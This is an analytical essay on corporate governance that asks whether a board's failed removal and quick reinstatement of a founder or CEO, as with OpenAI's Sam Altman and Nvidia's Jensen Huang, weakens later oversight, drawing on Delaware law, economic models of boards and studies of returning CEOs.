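# Does Reinstating an Ousted Founder Weaken Later Board Oversight?

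## How a leader is removed and reinstated, and what weaker oversight would mean

Company boards sometimes force out a founder or chief executive and then soon reinstate them. This may make the leader harder to remove or restrain later, or it may only reveal power the leader already had. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023 and reinstated him within five days. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, parted with its co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 and took him back in under two weeks.

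Board oversight is the board's ability and willingness to get information from a chief executive, overrule their decisions and, if necessary, dismiss them. A failed removal is an attempt to force out a leader that is defeated, or that succeeds but is soon reversed by the board.

### Who can dismiss whom

A chief executive answers to the directors, who answer to whoever elects them. Nvidia, OpenAI and many other large US companies are Delaware corporations, and the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* puts a company's board in charge unless its charter, the founding document, says otherwise. Shareholders normally cannot dismiss a chief executive themselves. *Removing Directors in Private Companies by Written Consent?* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2018) describes a case in which shareholders of a private company tried to do so by written consent, and a Delaware court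 held that only the board could hire and fire officers. A Delaware court had already struck down a bylaw giving shareholders this power in 2015, though a charter may still reserve it to them, according to the law firm Hodgson Russ' note on the case, *Gorman v. Salamone*.

Shareholders with a majority of the voting shares can remove any or all directors without giving a reason. The main exception is a classified board, whose directors are elected in groups in different years. Shareholders need cause to remove these directors unless the charter says otherwise, and if there are three groups, they must wait through two annual elections to replace a majority. Directors cannot remove one another, according to Mondaq's *Removal of directors of a Delaware corporation*. A board that dismisses a founder as chief executive may therefore still have the founder as a director.

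A founder with most of the votes can remove any director who might try to dismiss them. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the prospectus for the rocket company's share offering, put Elon Musk's share of the votes after the offering at about 82.4%, and Axios' *Musk declares himself CEO for life* (2026) concluded that no one else can remove him.

In other companies, a nonprofit parent has the role shareholders would normally have. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, and can replace them at any time. The company's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) gives the nonprofit's board the sole power to appoint those directors, but its power to remove them is not exclusive, as the Not For Private Gain campaigners point out in their *November update*. When the structure took effect in October 2025, Altman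 and all but one of the other Foundation directors also sat on the Group's board, so the people who could replace the Group's directors were largely those same directors.

Even when the rules let directors dismiss a chief executive, the dismissal will last only if they have a successor whom the staff will follow and investors who will keep their money in. People with no vote on the board can withhold both. In 2023 hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless Altman came back, and investors also campaigned for his return, according to Michigan Public's *Sam Altman becomes the latest 'boomerang CEO'* (2023). At Nvidia the pressure came from the stock market, the technology industry and the White House. The chair, Harvey Jones, had said on an earnings call that the board did not intend to bring Huang back. Days later, after a sharp sell-off in the shares and public lobbying by technology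 founders, the directors voted unanimously to reinstate him, according to *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026). President Donald Trump took credit, saying, "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," as quoted in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026).

The board gave other reasons. Nvidia announced that the directors had held a series of meetings with Huang, were satisfied with his candour, and had received input from senior levels of the US government that left them confident about national security. Both accounts may be partly true. A board that gives way to pressure has learned that it could not use its power, whereas one that changes its mind because of new facts has used its power twice, and its later oversight need not be weaker.

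### Three kinds of return

The label "boomerang CEO" covers any former chief executive who takes the same post again, and it lumps together very different histories.

Some leaders step down voluntarily and return years later. Michael Dell stepped down as chief executive of Dell in 2004, and the board asked him to return in 2007. Nobody had tried to remove him, so his return doesn't show whether the board could have.

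Others come back years after a board has forced them out. Twitter's board fired Jack Dorsey in 2008 and he returned in 2015. Here the removal worked. Other people ran Twitter for seven years, and rehiring Dorsey was a fresh appointment. A board might hesitate to fire a founder for a second time, but that is a different worry from finding that the first firing could not hold. (Steve Jobs, who left Apple in 1985 and returned in 1997, usually appears in the same lists, although he had not been its chief executive the first time.)

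A reversal within days or weeks bears most directly on oversight. The directors who acted must either work with the person they tried to remove or leave, and everyone in the company has watched them lose. Little else has changed. Kalin Kolev, a business professor who studies returning chief executives, told NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public, that the company and its surroundings were much as Altman had left them a few days earlier. Findings about executives who return years later to a changed market therefore apply poorly to these cases. Kolev's co-author Chris Bingham, however, expected the turmoil inside OpenAI to have a lasting effect.

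Huang formally resigned, but his case belongs with the failed removals because the board then refused his offer to return and failed to keep him out.

### What weaker oversight would look like

Nobody outside a boardroom can observe how willing directors are to act, so any test has to rely on outcomes.

The clearest sign of weaker oversight would be that the board becomes less likely to dismiss a leader for the same conduct. If a board dismisses a chief executive for misleading it, reinstates them and later tolerates the same behaviour, its oversight has weakened. This is hard to test because leaders seldom repeat their conduct in a comparable form, and a single company provides one or two observations at most.

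Large samples allow a statistical substitute, turnover-performance sensitivity, which is how much the chance of a chief executive's dismissal rises when the company does badly. Jenter and Lewellen (2020), in *Performance-induced CEO turnover*, ranked US companies by stock returns relative to their industry. In the top tenth about 8% of chief executives left in a given year, and in the bottom tenth about 18%. One of their methods treats the departures in the top tenth as unrelated to performance (ordinary retirements, for instance) and attributes the excess lower down to bad results. With their more exact figures, the yearly chance of a departure caused by bad results in the bottom tenth is

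(18.73% − 7.69%) ÷ (100% − 7.69%) ≈ 12%

where the division allows for people who would have left anyway. For leaders whom no run of bad results could dislodge, the figure would be near zero.

Companies rarely admit to firing anyone, so researchers usually classify exits as forced or voluntary by age, timing and press reports. Under this classification, the yearly rate of forced exits falls from 4.6% in a chief executive's second year to 1.0% from the seventeenth year on, while Jenter and Lewellen's own measure falls only from 7.0% to 5.3%. They argue that much of the apparent entrenchment, meaning protection from dismissal even when the company would gain from a change, comes from assuming that people near retirement age leave willingly. Researchers studying reinstated leaders could easily make a similar mistake by taking a quiet, negotiated exit as proof that the board's oversight had weakened.

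OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman because, as OpenAI (2023) announced, he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and Huang left after reports about his personal life. Neither departure was a response to poor results. Turnover-performance sensitivity would therefore also miss a change in oversight if a board remained as willing to dismiss a leader for a bad year but became less willing to do so for a lack of candour.

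It is easier to see whether the directors who acted keep their seats. Of the four remaining OpenAI directors named in the 2023 announcement, only Adam D'Angelo sat on the new initial board that OpenAI presented when Altman returned. At Nvidia, Jones stayed on as chair. Such exits matter partly because of who fills the empty seats. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call a director co-opted if he or she joined after the current chief executive took office, since the chief executive probably had a say in the choice. Across some 1,500 of the larger listed US companies between 1996 and 2010, such directors made up 47% of the average board. Where their share was one standard deviation higher, forced turnover was about two-thirds less sensitive to performance. The pattern also held for co-opted directors who counted as independent under the usual rules. However, the study treats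 every departure before the age of 60 as forced, which is a crude rule. Its definition of co-option also relies only on dates, which can mislead after a failed removal. A director who joins as part of the settlement counts as co-opted even if the outgoing directors insisted on the appointment to keep the leader in check.

Another sign would be that less information reaches the board. OpenAI's directors made this kind of complaint about Altman, saying that his lack of candour hindered them in doing their job. After a failed removal, employees might well hesitate to take a concern to directors who have just lost. Outsiders learn of such problems late, through testimony or leaks, if at all. They can see the formal reporting lines, which may even improve, but not whether unwelcome news reaches the board through them. For example, shortly before it reinstated Huang, Nvidia formed a committee of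 independent directors to oversee export controls and national security. When he returned, it announced a search for a chief compliance officer who will report to a board committee.

Last, a board may lose formal powers, for instance through a charter amendment that raises the vote needed for a dismissal. Miah and Hasan (2025), in *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions*, link co-opted boards to more rules that shield a company from hostile buyers, so a change in who sits on the board may lead to a change in the rules. Such rule changes leave a written record, but an unchanged charter is weak evidence that oversight is intact, because directors can keep every formal power and still be afraid to use it.

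### The selection problem

Leaders who survive a removal attempt were often stronger to begin with, so even if they are safer afterwards on all these measures, that would not show that surviving made them safer. Invented numbers show how large this effect can be.

In a hypothetical group of 100 leaders, 20 are strong, perhaps because staff would leave with them, and the other 80 are ordinary. Each board tries once to remove its leader. An attempt succeeds 25% of the time against a strong leader and 90% of the time against an ordinary one.

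| Invented figures | Strong | Ordinary | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Removed by the first attempt | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Still in post | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Expected removals in a second attempt | 3.75 | 7.2 | 10.95 |

The first attempt to remove a leader succeeds in 77% of cases. A second attempt against the remaining 23 leaders would succeed in an expected 10.95 cases, or about 48%. The rate falls because strong leaders make up 65% of this group, up from 20% of the original one, even though no leader has gained any power.

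If surviving an attempt also halved every leader's chance of removal, the second attempt would succeed about 24% of the time. Someone who looked only at the totals would see a fall of 53 percentage points and might attribute all of it to the failed attempt, although 29 of those points come from selection. The same error can hide an effect in the opposite direction. If second attempts succeeded 60% of the time, the survivors would have become easier to remove, but the drop from 77% would make them look more secure.

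Research on ordinary dismissals faces the same difficulty. In *CEO tenure and the performance-turnover relation*, Dikolli, Mayew and Nanda (2014) found that chief executives become less likely to be dismissed for poor performance the longer they serve. They note two possible explanations. Long-serving chief executives may have shown their ability through years of results, or their long tenure may be a sign of weak governance.

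One way to separate cause from selection is to compare leaders who survived a removal attempt with leaders who never faced one, matched on voting control, founder status, company results and standing with staff. If the survivors are later more secure in their jobs than their counterparts, surviving probably contributed. Matching is difficult because the loyalty of employees and investors often becomes visible only when a board tries to remove the leader. Boards also presumably move against leaders they expect to beat, so the survivors will include many whom their boards underestimated.

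The alternative is to compare oversight of the same leader before and after the reinstatement, which controls for the leader's fixed traits. If the failed removal only revealed power the leader already had, the board's formal powers and the information it receives should stay much the same, whereas they should change abruptly at the reinstatement if that is what weakened oversight. But the company also changes over time, and a chief executive whose company multiplies in value over the next few years will gain leverage from that alone.

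Coles and colleagues had better evidence on co-opted directors. They compared each company with itself over time, then used 2002 stock-exchange rules requiring a majority of independent directors. Companies that fell short had to appoint new directors, which raised their share of co-opted directors for a reason unrelated to the chief executive's power. The results largely held up. No comparable rule has made removal attempts fail at some companies and not others, so the evidence on reinstated leaders has to come from weaker comparisons.

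Better data would not remove another complication, which is that real directors learn from a failed first attempt, unlike those in the invented example. A board that cannot tell which kind of leader it faces would put its chance of success at 77% before the first attempt, and should lower that to 48% after a failure. If it acts only on better than even odds, it would try once and never again. The failed attempt would then weaken oversight purely by revealing power the leader already had.

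## What economic models predict after a failed removal

Economists have modeled how directors weigh what they would gain from dismissing a leader against what they would lose if the attempt failed. The four models below describe ordinary dismissals, and none includes a leader whom the board dismisses and then reinstates. Their implications for a failed removal are therefore inferences, which depend on what the directors learned from the failure or how it changed their position.

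### Leaders who are hard to replace

Hermalin and Weisbach (1998), in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO*, treat a board's membership as the result of bargaining between the directors and the chief executive. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach (2008), in *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance*, set out the order of moves:

1. The company does well or badly, and the board revises its view of the chief executive's ability.
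2. The board either hires a replacement or keeps the incumbent and bargains with them over salary and the board's future members.
3. The board decides whether to pay for a closer look at the chief executive's ability. A more independent board is more likely to do so.
4. The board again keeps or replaces the chief executive, and final profits depend on the ability of whoever is then in charge.

The chief executive enjoys being in charge, and closer scrutiny can only increase the risk of losing the job, so they want a board that is unlikely to scrutinize them. Good results give them the power to bargain for such a board, because a replacement would probably be worse. The directors then give up more independence than money, because they regard their current level of independence as the best one, and a small move away from it lowers their payoff only slightly. For example, if moving a distance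 d from the best level lowers their payoff by d², a move of 0.1 lowers it by only 0.01, while a pay rise of 0.1 lowers it by the full 0.1.

The key assumption is that a chief executive's power comes from their perceived ability relative to possible successors, so a failed removal matters only if it changes that comparison. When hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to leave, the directors presumably learned that the company would be worth less under any successor than they had thought. In the model, a chief executive in that position can bargain for a friendlier board. The model is harder to apply to political pressure. If Nvidia's directors reinstated Huang because the White House wanted them to, they learned little about his ability, although a successor the government disliked would also have been a worse choice.

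In this model, a failed removal can both reveal a leader's power and weaken oversight. The leader may have been irreplaceable all along, but directors had no reason to give up seats until they knew this. The new members who take those seats stay on after the crisis. Graham, Kim and Leary (2017), in *CEO Power and Board Dynamics*, point out that the next chief executive inherits the weaker board and starts from a stronger position. They tested the model on US listed companies from 1918 to 2011 and found that boards change slowly. On average, companies that started with mostly independent directors still had mostly independent directors 30 years later, and boards dominated by insiders were just as persistent.

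Much of the other evidence in *CEO-Board Dynamics*, by Graham, Kim and Leary, also fits bargaining models. The share of independent directors rises when a new chief executive arrives and falls the longer they stay, especially after strong results. However, when stock-exchange rules began to require independent majorities in the early 2000s, this decline disappeared, and long-serving chief executives were more likely to become board chair instead. A reinstated leader who cannot get friendly directors might likewise seek power in another form. The abstract of a later version of the paper also reports results that bargaining models do not capture.

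### What a dismissal costs the board

Boards also keep chief executives whom they could improve on. Taylor (2010), in *Why are CEOs Rarely Fired?*, estimated how costly a dismissal must seem to directors for it to happen as rarely as it does. The model has a board and a chief executive of uncertain ability. As results come in, the board revises its estimate of that ability and decides whether to keep the chief executive or pay the cost of replacing them. In simplified form, it dismisses when

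expected gain from a replacement > direct cost + entrenchment cost

The direct cost includes severance pay. Knowledge at Wharton explains that the entrenchment cost, such as the loss of a personal relationship with the chief executive, affects directors but not shareholders.

Taylor's model matches the low rate of dismissals only if the average board behaves as if replacing the chief executive costs shareholders at least $200 million, most of it from entrenchment. The Fiscal Times' *The Cost of Entrenchment* (2011) puts the average entrenchment cost at about $1 billion per dismissal and the average direct cost at $300 million. According to Roberto (2011), Taylor estimated that boards would dismiss over 10% of chief executives a year if they ignored entrenchment costs, compared with the actual 2%.

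These figures depend on the dismissal rate used in the model. If, as Jenter and Lewellen argue, many apparently voluntary exits are really responses to bad results, the true dismissal rate is above 2% and the true cost is lower. Some of the estimated cost may also be a real cost to the company. Nickerson (2013), in *A Structural Estimation of the Cost of Suboptimal Matching*, put the cost of switching chief executives at 20% of the median company's annual earnings and found that earnings fall when companies finally switch.

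A failed removal could raise both costs. If employees have shown they would leave with the leader, the next dismissal will do the company more harm, and directors who have had to reverse themselves in public may dread another reversal. It could also lower the entrenchment cost. If directors had held back to protect a friendship with the chief executive, the first attempt has probably ruined that friendship. Taylor's estimate is for an average board, so it cannot show which of these effects is larger.

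In a newer version of the model, the board also sets the chief executive's pay. When the chief executive is harder to dismiss, the threat of dismissal is less motivating, so the board relies more on performance pay. Lyman (2025), in *Reputation, Entrenchment, and Dynamic Managerial Incentives*, studied North American listed companies and found 1,260 forced exits in 42,513 company-years, or about 3% a year. Lyman estimates that removing entrenchment would cut average pay by 9.1%. If a failed removal makes the leader harder to dismiss, the leader's performance pay should therefore grow afterwards. This would show up in a listed company's filings even if nobody tried to remove the leader again.

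Lyman also found that boards learn slowly about a chief executive's quality from company results, with about 40% of the initial uncertainty remaining after 15 years. A crisis of a few days should hardly change directors' view of a leader's ability, unless a staff revolt is far more informative than a year's profits. If a board's behaviour changes suddenly after a reinstatement, the more likely reason is a change in the perceived cost of dismissal.

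In these estimates, replacing a chief executive was only about 15% costlier for boards with low formal independence than for boards with high formal independence. A reinstated leader who bargained for fewer independent directors, as in Hermalin and Weisbach's model, might therefore gain less protection than the change in membership suggests. Coles and colleagues' results on co-opted directors also suggest this.

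Weaker oversight is not necessarily bad for shareholders. Taylor notes that shareholders may accept some entrenchment to attract a talented chief executive. Adams and colleagues describe models in which a strong board can use the threat of dismissal to force pay concessions, which gives the chief executive less reason to put effort into the company in the first place.

### Why directors with doubts stay silent

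Both models treat the board as a single decision-maker. In practice, each director decides separately, and one who opposes the chief executive and loses may face the consequences alone.

*Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998) models a chief executive and a board of two. Each director privately receives information about the chief executive's ability, then decides whether to reveal any doubts. A director who reveals doubts and is in the minority risks losing their seat. Directors are therefore reluctant to oppose management, and votes are often unanimous. Both directors may vote for the chief executive even when both have doubts.

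The model's key assumption is that the chief executive can eject critics. Directors may be unsure of this until they see a removal fail and the directors who supported it leave. The model then predicts less dissent and more unanimous votes, which would make unanimity poor evidence of agreement. Nvidia's directors were unanimous in reinstating Huang, perhaps because new facts had persuaded all of them, or perhaps because nobody wanted to be the only one against.

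Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012), in *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, study larger boards, on which each director has to guess what several others will do. The chief executive is either good or poor, and each director receives a private signal of which, which is right more often than not. The directors then discuss the chief executive, and each may reveal or hide any doubts. With probability ρ, the chief executive finds out what each director said. The directors then vote, and a simple majority can replace the chief executive.

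At the end, everyone learns whether the person in charge is good or poor. If poor, each director suffers a loss q, through the value of their shares or damage to their reputation. A director who voted for dismissal and lost also pays a personal cost c, such as not being renominated. Those who only voiced doubts in the discussion pay c if the chief executive stays and finds out. Directors with doubts speak and vote honestly only if

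ρc/q ≤ P × (b − r) / (1 − P)

P is the probability that a director with doubts assigns to a majority sharing them. Given those doubts, b is the probability that the current chief executive is poor, and r is the probability that a replacement would be poor. The formula uses ρc instead of c because after an honest discussion everyone knows how the vote will go, so nobody votes on the losing side and the only remaining risk is from having spoken up. If the condition fails, every director praises the chief executive and votes to keep them.

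Suppose a board has three directors, half of all candidates are good and each director's signal is right 70% of the time. For a director with doubts, b is 70%, r is 50% and P is 79%. The right-hand side is 0.79 × 0.2 / 0.21, or about 0.75. If the expected loss from speaking up is more than 0.75q, the chief executive keeps the job even when all three directors have doubts.

In this model, the vote decides whether the leader goes. OpenAI's directors won their vote, but the leader they dismissed came back. The model can apply to a failed removal only if success means that a majority votes for dismissal and the dismissal holds.

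### A director's decision after a failure

Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's condition can be turned into a simpler rule. Let B be the gain from success, which in their model is q(b − r), and let C be the expected personal cost of failure, ρc. A director who puts the chance of success at p acts if

pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p > C/(B + C)

With B = 2 and C = 3, the threshold for acting is a 60% chance of success. In the invented example above, 77% of first attempts succeeded. A director who expects those odds acts, because the expected payoff is 0.77 × 2 − 0.23 × 3 = 0.85. After a failure, the same director should expect about a 48% chance of success. The expected payoff is then 0.48 × 2 − 0.52 × 3 = −0.60, so the director does not act, even if the leader has gained no power. The decision changes only if B rises above about 3.3 or C falls below about 1.8.

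The odds may also fall below 48% because each director depends on the others' votes. Suppose a director sees a 77% chance that a dismissal would hold if a majority voted for it, but only a 75% chance of getting that majority. The overall chance is then about 58%, already just under the threshold. After a public failure, directors have reason to lower both estimates, since their colleagues watched the same events and may be less willing to vote for dismissal.

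This weakening is reversible. If the leader later loses the support of employees or investors, p rises again and the same directors may act. The board would recover less easily if the leader had used the victory to fill it with allies. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model also implies that directors may act late rather than never. In a version with two rounds of voting, public evidence about the chief executive arrives between the rounds. Directors with high personal costs wait for this evidence, even though they lose more if the chief executive turns out to be poor. By analogy, a board that has failed once might wait until everyone can see the damage.

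Good public news can delay them further. Suppose the three directors in the example also see a public signal, such as the company's results, that is right 60% of the time. If the signal is favourable, the largest loss they will accept to speak honestly falls from 0.75q to about 0.33q, partly because a director with doubts now expects the others to support the chief executive. If the same holds for doubts about a leader's candour, directors would find those doubts especially hard to raise again while the company is booming.

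The board may also receive less information. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu summarise a 2007 model by Adams and Ferreira in which a chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice but also closer monitoring. A reinstated leader has seen how the directors can use information and may share less of it. The model also implies that a chief executive might tell a friendlier board more, because it poses less of a threat, so a board could become better informed and less willing to act.

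### How a failure could strengthen oversight

So far B has stayed the same, while C has stayed the same or risen. A failed removal could instead raise B or lower C, which would make a second attempt more likely.

The attempt makes the complaint public, so directors who had private doubts now know that others shared them, as do investors and regulators. In the three-director example, an unfavourable public signal raises the highest cost at which directors will speak honestly from 0.75q to about 1.28q. Publicity may also increase q, and with it B. In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, q can include penalties that shareholders impose on directors who keep a poor chief executive, and these would presumably be heavier if the directors had ignored a well-known warning. If B doubled to 4 while C stayed at 3, the threshold would fall to 43%, and a director who expected 48% would act.

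New directors could have the same effect. Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu predict that boards make better dismissal decisions when their members own more shares, which increases q, or are institutional or activist investors, who have less to fear from the chief executive. If replacing the old directors with such members halved C to 1.5 while B stayed at 2, the threshold would again be 43%.

The directors may also be better prepared the second time. The 48% figure applies if they repeat the first attempt, but they now know who objected and what they lacked. If they had no credible successor, they can find one. Celentano and Mello (2024) found that succession plans reduce the losses from replacing a chief executive and help boards judge successors more accurately from the start.

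Some indirect evidence supports this more hopeful view. Graham and colleagues found that board independence declines less over a chief executive's tenure after activist investors have targeted the company. Like a failed removal, an activist campaign is a public challenge that can leave the leader in place. However, activists usually have money and votes of their own, and directors who have just lost may have neither.

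In these models, whether a failed removal strengthens or weakens oversight depends largely on how people interpret the reversal and who chooses the new directors. If outsiders conclude that the complaint was sound but the board was too weak, the episode is bad public news about the leader. If they conclude that the leader was innocent, it is good news, and the next director with doubts will find it harder to speak up. New directors lower C if investors or the departing directors choose them, but probably raise it if they owe their seats to the leader.

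Even independent-minded new directors may not strengthen oversight. Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino show in *Deadlock on the Board* that directors may knowingly keep a policy they all consider the worst, because they fear they will disagree about what is best in the future. A chief executive can exploit this by appointing unbiased or even hostile directors, so that the board is too divided to act. A compromise board of rival camps could therefore leave a reinstated leader more secure than its membership suggests.

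The table applies each model to a leader whom the board has taken back. The last row gives the opposite prediction.

| Model | Later dismissals | Board membership | Dissent | Data that could test it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermalin and Weisbach | Rarer, if the failure showed that successors would be worse | Fewer independent directors | Less scrutiny of the leader | Board seats and the chair before and after the return, compared with similar companies |
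| Warther | Rarer | Directors who dissented and lost leave | Rare, with mostly unanimous votes | Board minutes and votes, which US companies rarely publish, and directors' departures |
| Taylor | Rarer, if dismissal now seems costlier | No prediction | No prediction | Dismissals after bad results |
| Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu | Rarer, or delayed until damage is public | Critics may not be renominated | Rare unless there is bad public news | Time between early warnings and dismissal, and directors' shareholdings |
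| Stronger oversight | More likely for the same conduct | More directors with large shareholdings or investor backing | More open | Who chose the new directors, and whether they later overrule or dismiss the leader |

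## Studies of chief executives who return

Testing these predictions would require data on many leaders who lost their post and regained it. The closest available studies are of boomerang CEOs, but most of these measure the company's share performance after the return, not what the board did.

### How companies perform under a returning leader

In the largest of these studies, Chris Bingham, Travis Howell and their colleagues looked at companies in the S&P Composite 1500, an index of larger listed US companies, between 1992 and 2017. They found 167 chief executives who had returned to the post, about 2.6% of the full sample of 6,429 (Derousseau, *OK Boomerang*, 2020).

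*Boomerang CEOs*, the researchers' own account in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that annual stock performance was 10.1% lower at companies with a returning leader than at companies whose leader was in the post for the first time. Shares of companies with returning leaders also lagged behind their industries, according to Derousseau. The gap remained when the researchers compared returning leaders with other chief executives hired in a crisis. It was wider in fast-changing industries and for founders.

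Founders made up 4% of all the chief executives but 44% of the returners. These rounded figures imply that more than a quarter of the founders in the sample were returners, compared with about 1.5% of the other chief executives. Bingham and Howell think returning founders do badly because they often lack the administrative skills that a large company in trouble needs. Alternatively, boards may have less choice about founders. A founder with a large stake and a board seat may be able to insist on returning, whereas a former chief executive with few shares returns only if the directors want them. Weak oversight would then be a cause of the return rather than a result of it. The published results do not separate the two explanations.

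The researchers' main explanation for returners in general is that a leader's knowledge of the business goes out of date while they are away, which can hardly happen in five days. They also blame poor succession planning. Shares in the retailer J.C. Penney rose when it announced that it had fired Ron Johnson, then fell when it announced that his predecessor, Myron Ullman, would return. The researchers take this as a sign that the company had no one else to appoint. A board in that position would also find it hard to dismiss the returning leader, however long the absence.

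The governance data firm Insightia disputes that returning leaders do harm, arguing that they inherit slumps rather than cause them. *Why boomerang CEOs aren’t the worst option, according to new data* (MacLellan, 2023) presents the firm's figures in a newsletter that Insightia's owner sponsors. Since 2018, 35 companies in the Russell 3000, a broader US index, had reappointed a former chief executive. Shares then rose at 16 of them and fell at 19. Insightia's argument is plausible, but its tally has no benchmark, so a fall counts as a decline even if rivals' shares fell further. Bingham and Howell's comparison with other crisis hires also answers part of Insightia's objection, but not all of it, because boards may go back to a former leader only in the worst crises.

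Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan examined 65 chief executives whom companies rehired between 1993 and 2005. According to *Rehiring CEOs may be in again* (Jones, 2007), the companies' shares lagged the S&P 500 by 25 percentage points in the year before the return and beat it by 8 over the next two years. However, *The Market for Comeback CEOs* (Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan, 2007) found no difference in share performance or accounting results between these companies and a control sample over the same two years. Perhaps companies that have fallen so far tend to recover somewhat whoever is in charge. The researchers concluded that the boards had hired the best candidate available in the circumstances, although share prices tended to fall when the companies announced the return.

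With so few companies, a finding of no difference is only weak evidence against a gap of 10 points a year. Suppose one company's annual return has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, an invented but not outlandish figure. The average annual gap between 65 companies and 65 controls over two years would then have a standard error of

40 × √(2 / (65 × 2)) ≈ 5 percentage points

where the first 2 stands for the two groups and the second for the two years. At the usual 5% significance level, researchers would detect a true gap of 10 points only about half the time. *Second Time Is A Charm?* is smaller still. In that study, *Second Time Is A Charm?* (2015), six of 12 returners improved on their predecessors' share performance, and Steve Jobs's results at Apple swamp the average.

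Better matching of companies could settle much of the dispute. Fahlenbrach's team found that a former chief executive who had stayed on the board had a 24% chance of getting the job back when the company looked for a new leader. Boards that could have rehired such a director but chose someone else are a natural comparison group. Researchers could match the two groups on industry, size and how far the shares had fallen, then compare what happened next. They would still have to allow for the quality of the other candidates, since a board with a good one has less reason to rehire a former chief executive. They should also leave out people who never really left, such as those who went from chief executive to co-chief executive and back, whom Bingham and Howell counted.

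### Former chief executives on the board

All but two of the 60 returning chief executives whom Fahlenbrach's team studied sat on the board that reappointed them, according to an article in *The Economist* quoted in *Recommended Reading* (2009). More recently, Stephen Hemsley retired as chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealth in 2017, stayed on its board and took over again in 2025, as Semafor's *Boomerang CEOs are corporate security blankets* (2025) reported.

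Fahlenbrach, Minton and Pan (2011), in *Former CEO Directors*, found that a successor's dismissal depended more on the company's relative performance when a former chief executive sat on the board. These companies also had better accounting results, and they could rehire the former leader if the successor performed extremely badly. This fits Hermalin and Weisbach's model, since a predecessor who already knows the business is a replacement the board can appoint immediately.

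If that is the reason, the effect should reverse when the predecessor takes the job back, because the board must now monitor the person it would have turned to in a crisis. A return could therefore make dismissal less likely even if nobody had tried to remove the leader before. This is an inference, since the published findings on dismissal concern successors, not returning leaders.

The higher turnover-performance sensitivity could also reflect the influence of former chief executives rather than good monitoring. Fahlenbrach and his co-authors found that more powerful former chief executives, as well as more successful ones, were more likely to be reappointed to the board. If a board dismissed a struggling successor because a powerful predecessor wanted the job back, the data would look the same as if it had monitored well.

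John Evans, Nandu Nagarajan and Jason Schloetzer examined 358 changes of chief executive at S&P 1500 companies from 1998 to 2001. *When Is it Wise to Retain Former CEOs on the Board?*, Schloetzer's summary in Chief Executive, reports that 130 of the departing leaders, or 36%, stayed on the board for at least two years. Their companies were more likely to choose a younger insider who had never been a chief executive, which suggests that the old leader had influenced the choice. Retaining a leader who was not a founder was associated with worse share performance over the next two years. Retaining a founder had no significant association with share performance, whereas Bingham and Howell found poor results when founders returned as chief executive.

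Quigley and Hambrick (2012), in *When the Former CEO Stays on as Board Chair*, studied the most powerful version of this arrangement. In their sample, 39% of departing chief executives stayed on as board chair for at least a year and 26% for at least three, which limited their successors' ability to change the company's direction. But directors sometimes side against a former leader. At the data storage company EMC, Michael Ruettgers remained chair after giving up the chief executive role in 2001, kept attending weekly operations meetings and publicly gave his successor, Joseph Tucci, an "F" for financial management and share performance. Schloetzer recounts that the board intervened in favour of Tucci, who kept the job.

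### Campaigns by former insiders

A former leader whom the board will not take back can ask shareholders to change the board. Cohn, Towner and Virani (2023), in *Quasi-Insider Shareholder Activism*, collected 280 public campaigns from 1995 to early 2021 by founders, former executives, and former or current directors. More than half were proxy contests, in which dissident shareholders ask the others to elect rival directors. In about a third of the campaigns, the activists sought control of the whole board, compared with 7% of hedge fund campaigns.

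Two summaries of this study each contain a mistake. Korn Ferry's *Board Focus* gives the period as 1995 to 2001, which is 20 years too short. Texas McCombs' *Spurned CEOs May Become Activist Shareholders* reports that 43% of the campaigns achieved their main objective. The paper's figure is 43.6%, or 122 of 280, and it counts a campaign as successful if the company implemented at least one of the stated objectives, even the least important. Among the 90 campaigns for control of the board, the rate was 51.1%, although the differences between types of campaign were not statistically significant.

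Cohn and his co-authors also recorded how the former chief executives had left. Of the 123 in their sample, 39.8% had gone involuntarily, whereas an earlier study by Parrino (1997) put the share among all departing chief executives at 13.0%. Together these figures imply that leaders who were forced out were about four times as likely to campaign as those who left willingly:

(39.8 / 13.0) ÷ (60.2 / 87.0) ≈ 4.4

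The ratio is rough because the two studies cover different companies and years. The leaders who had been forced out also started their campaigns sooner, a median of 308 days after departure, compared with 423 days for all the former chief executives.

Campaigns succeeded more often when the campaigner owned more shares and when the company had done badly. The success rate was about 8.5 points higher when the campaigner's stake was 13.8 percentage points larger, and about 10 points higher when the stock's return over the previous year was 48 points lower. Directors who dismiss a leader with a large stake therefore have reason to fear a bad first year under the successor, even if the dismissal was justified.

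Destiny Media Technologies, a small internet media company, fired its founder, Steven Vestergaard, as chief executive in 2017. Two years later he nominated himself and four others for all five board seats, and lost. François Fornieri, the founder of the Belgian women's health company Mithra, resigned as a director in June 2022, citing personal reasons. In October 2023 he returned with a group of shareholders and succeeded in removing four directors, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Issuers see former directors take on activist role* (2024).

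These campaigns show that a dismissal can still be challenged a year or more later. They are weak evidence of how often that happens at large companies, because the median target had only $138 million in assets. Most former leaders with the means to campaign publicly never do so. Cohn and colleagues identified 687 former chief executives who had kept at least 5% of their old company's shares, but only 101 campaigns that began while a former leader held such a stake, about one for every seven former executives. Some of the others may have got what they wanted in private, which the data would not capture.

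### Forced exits and second terms

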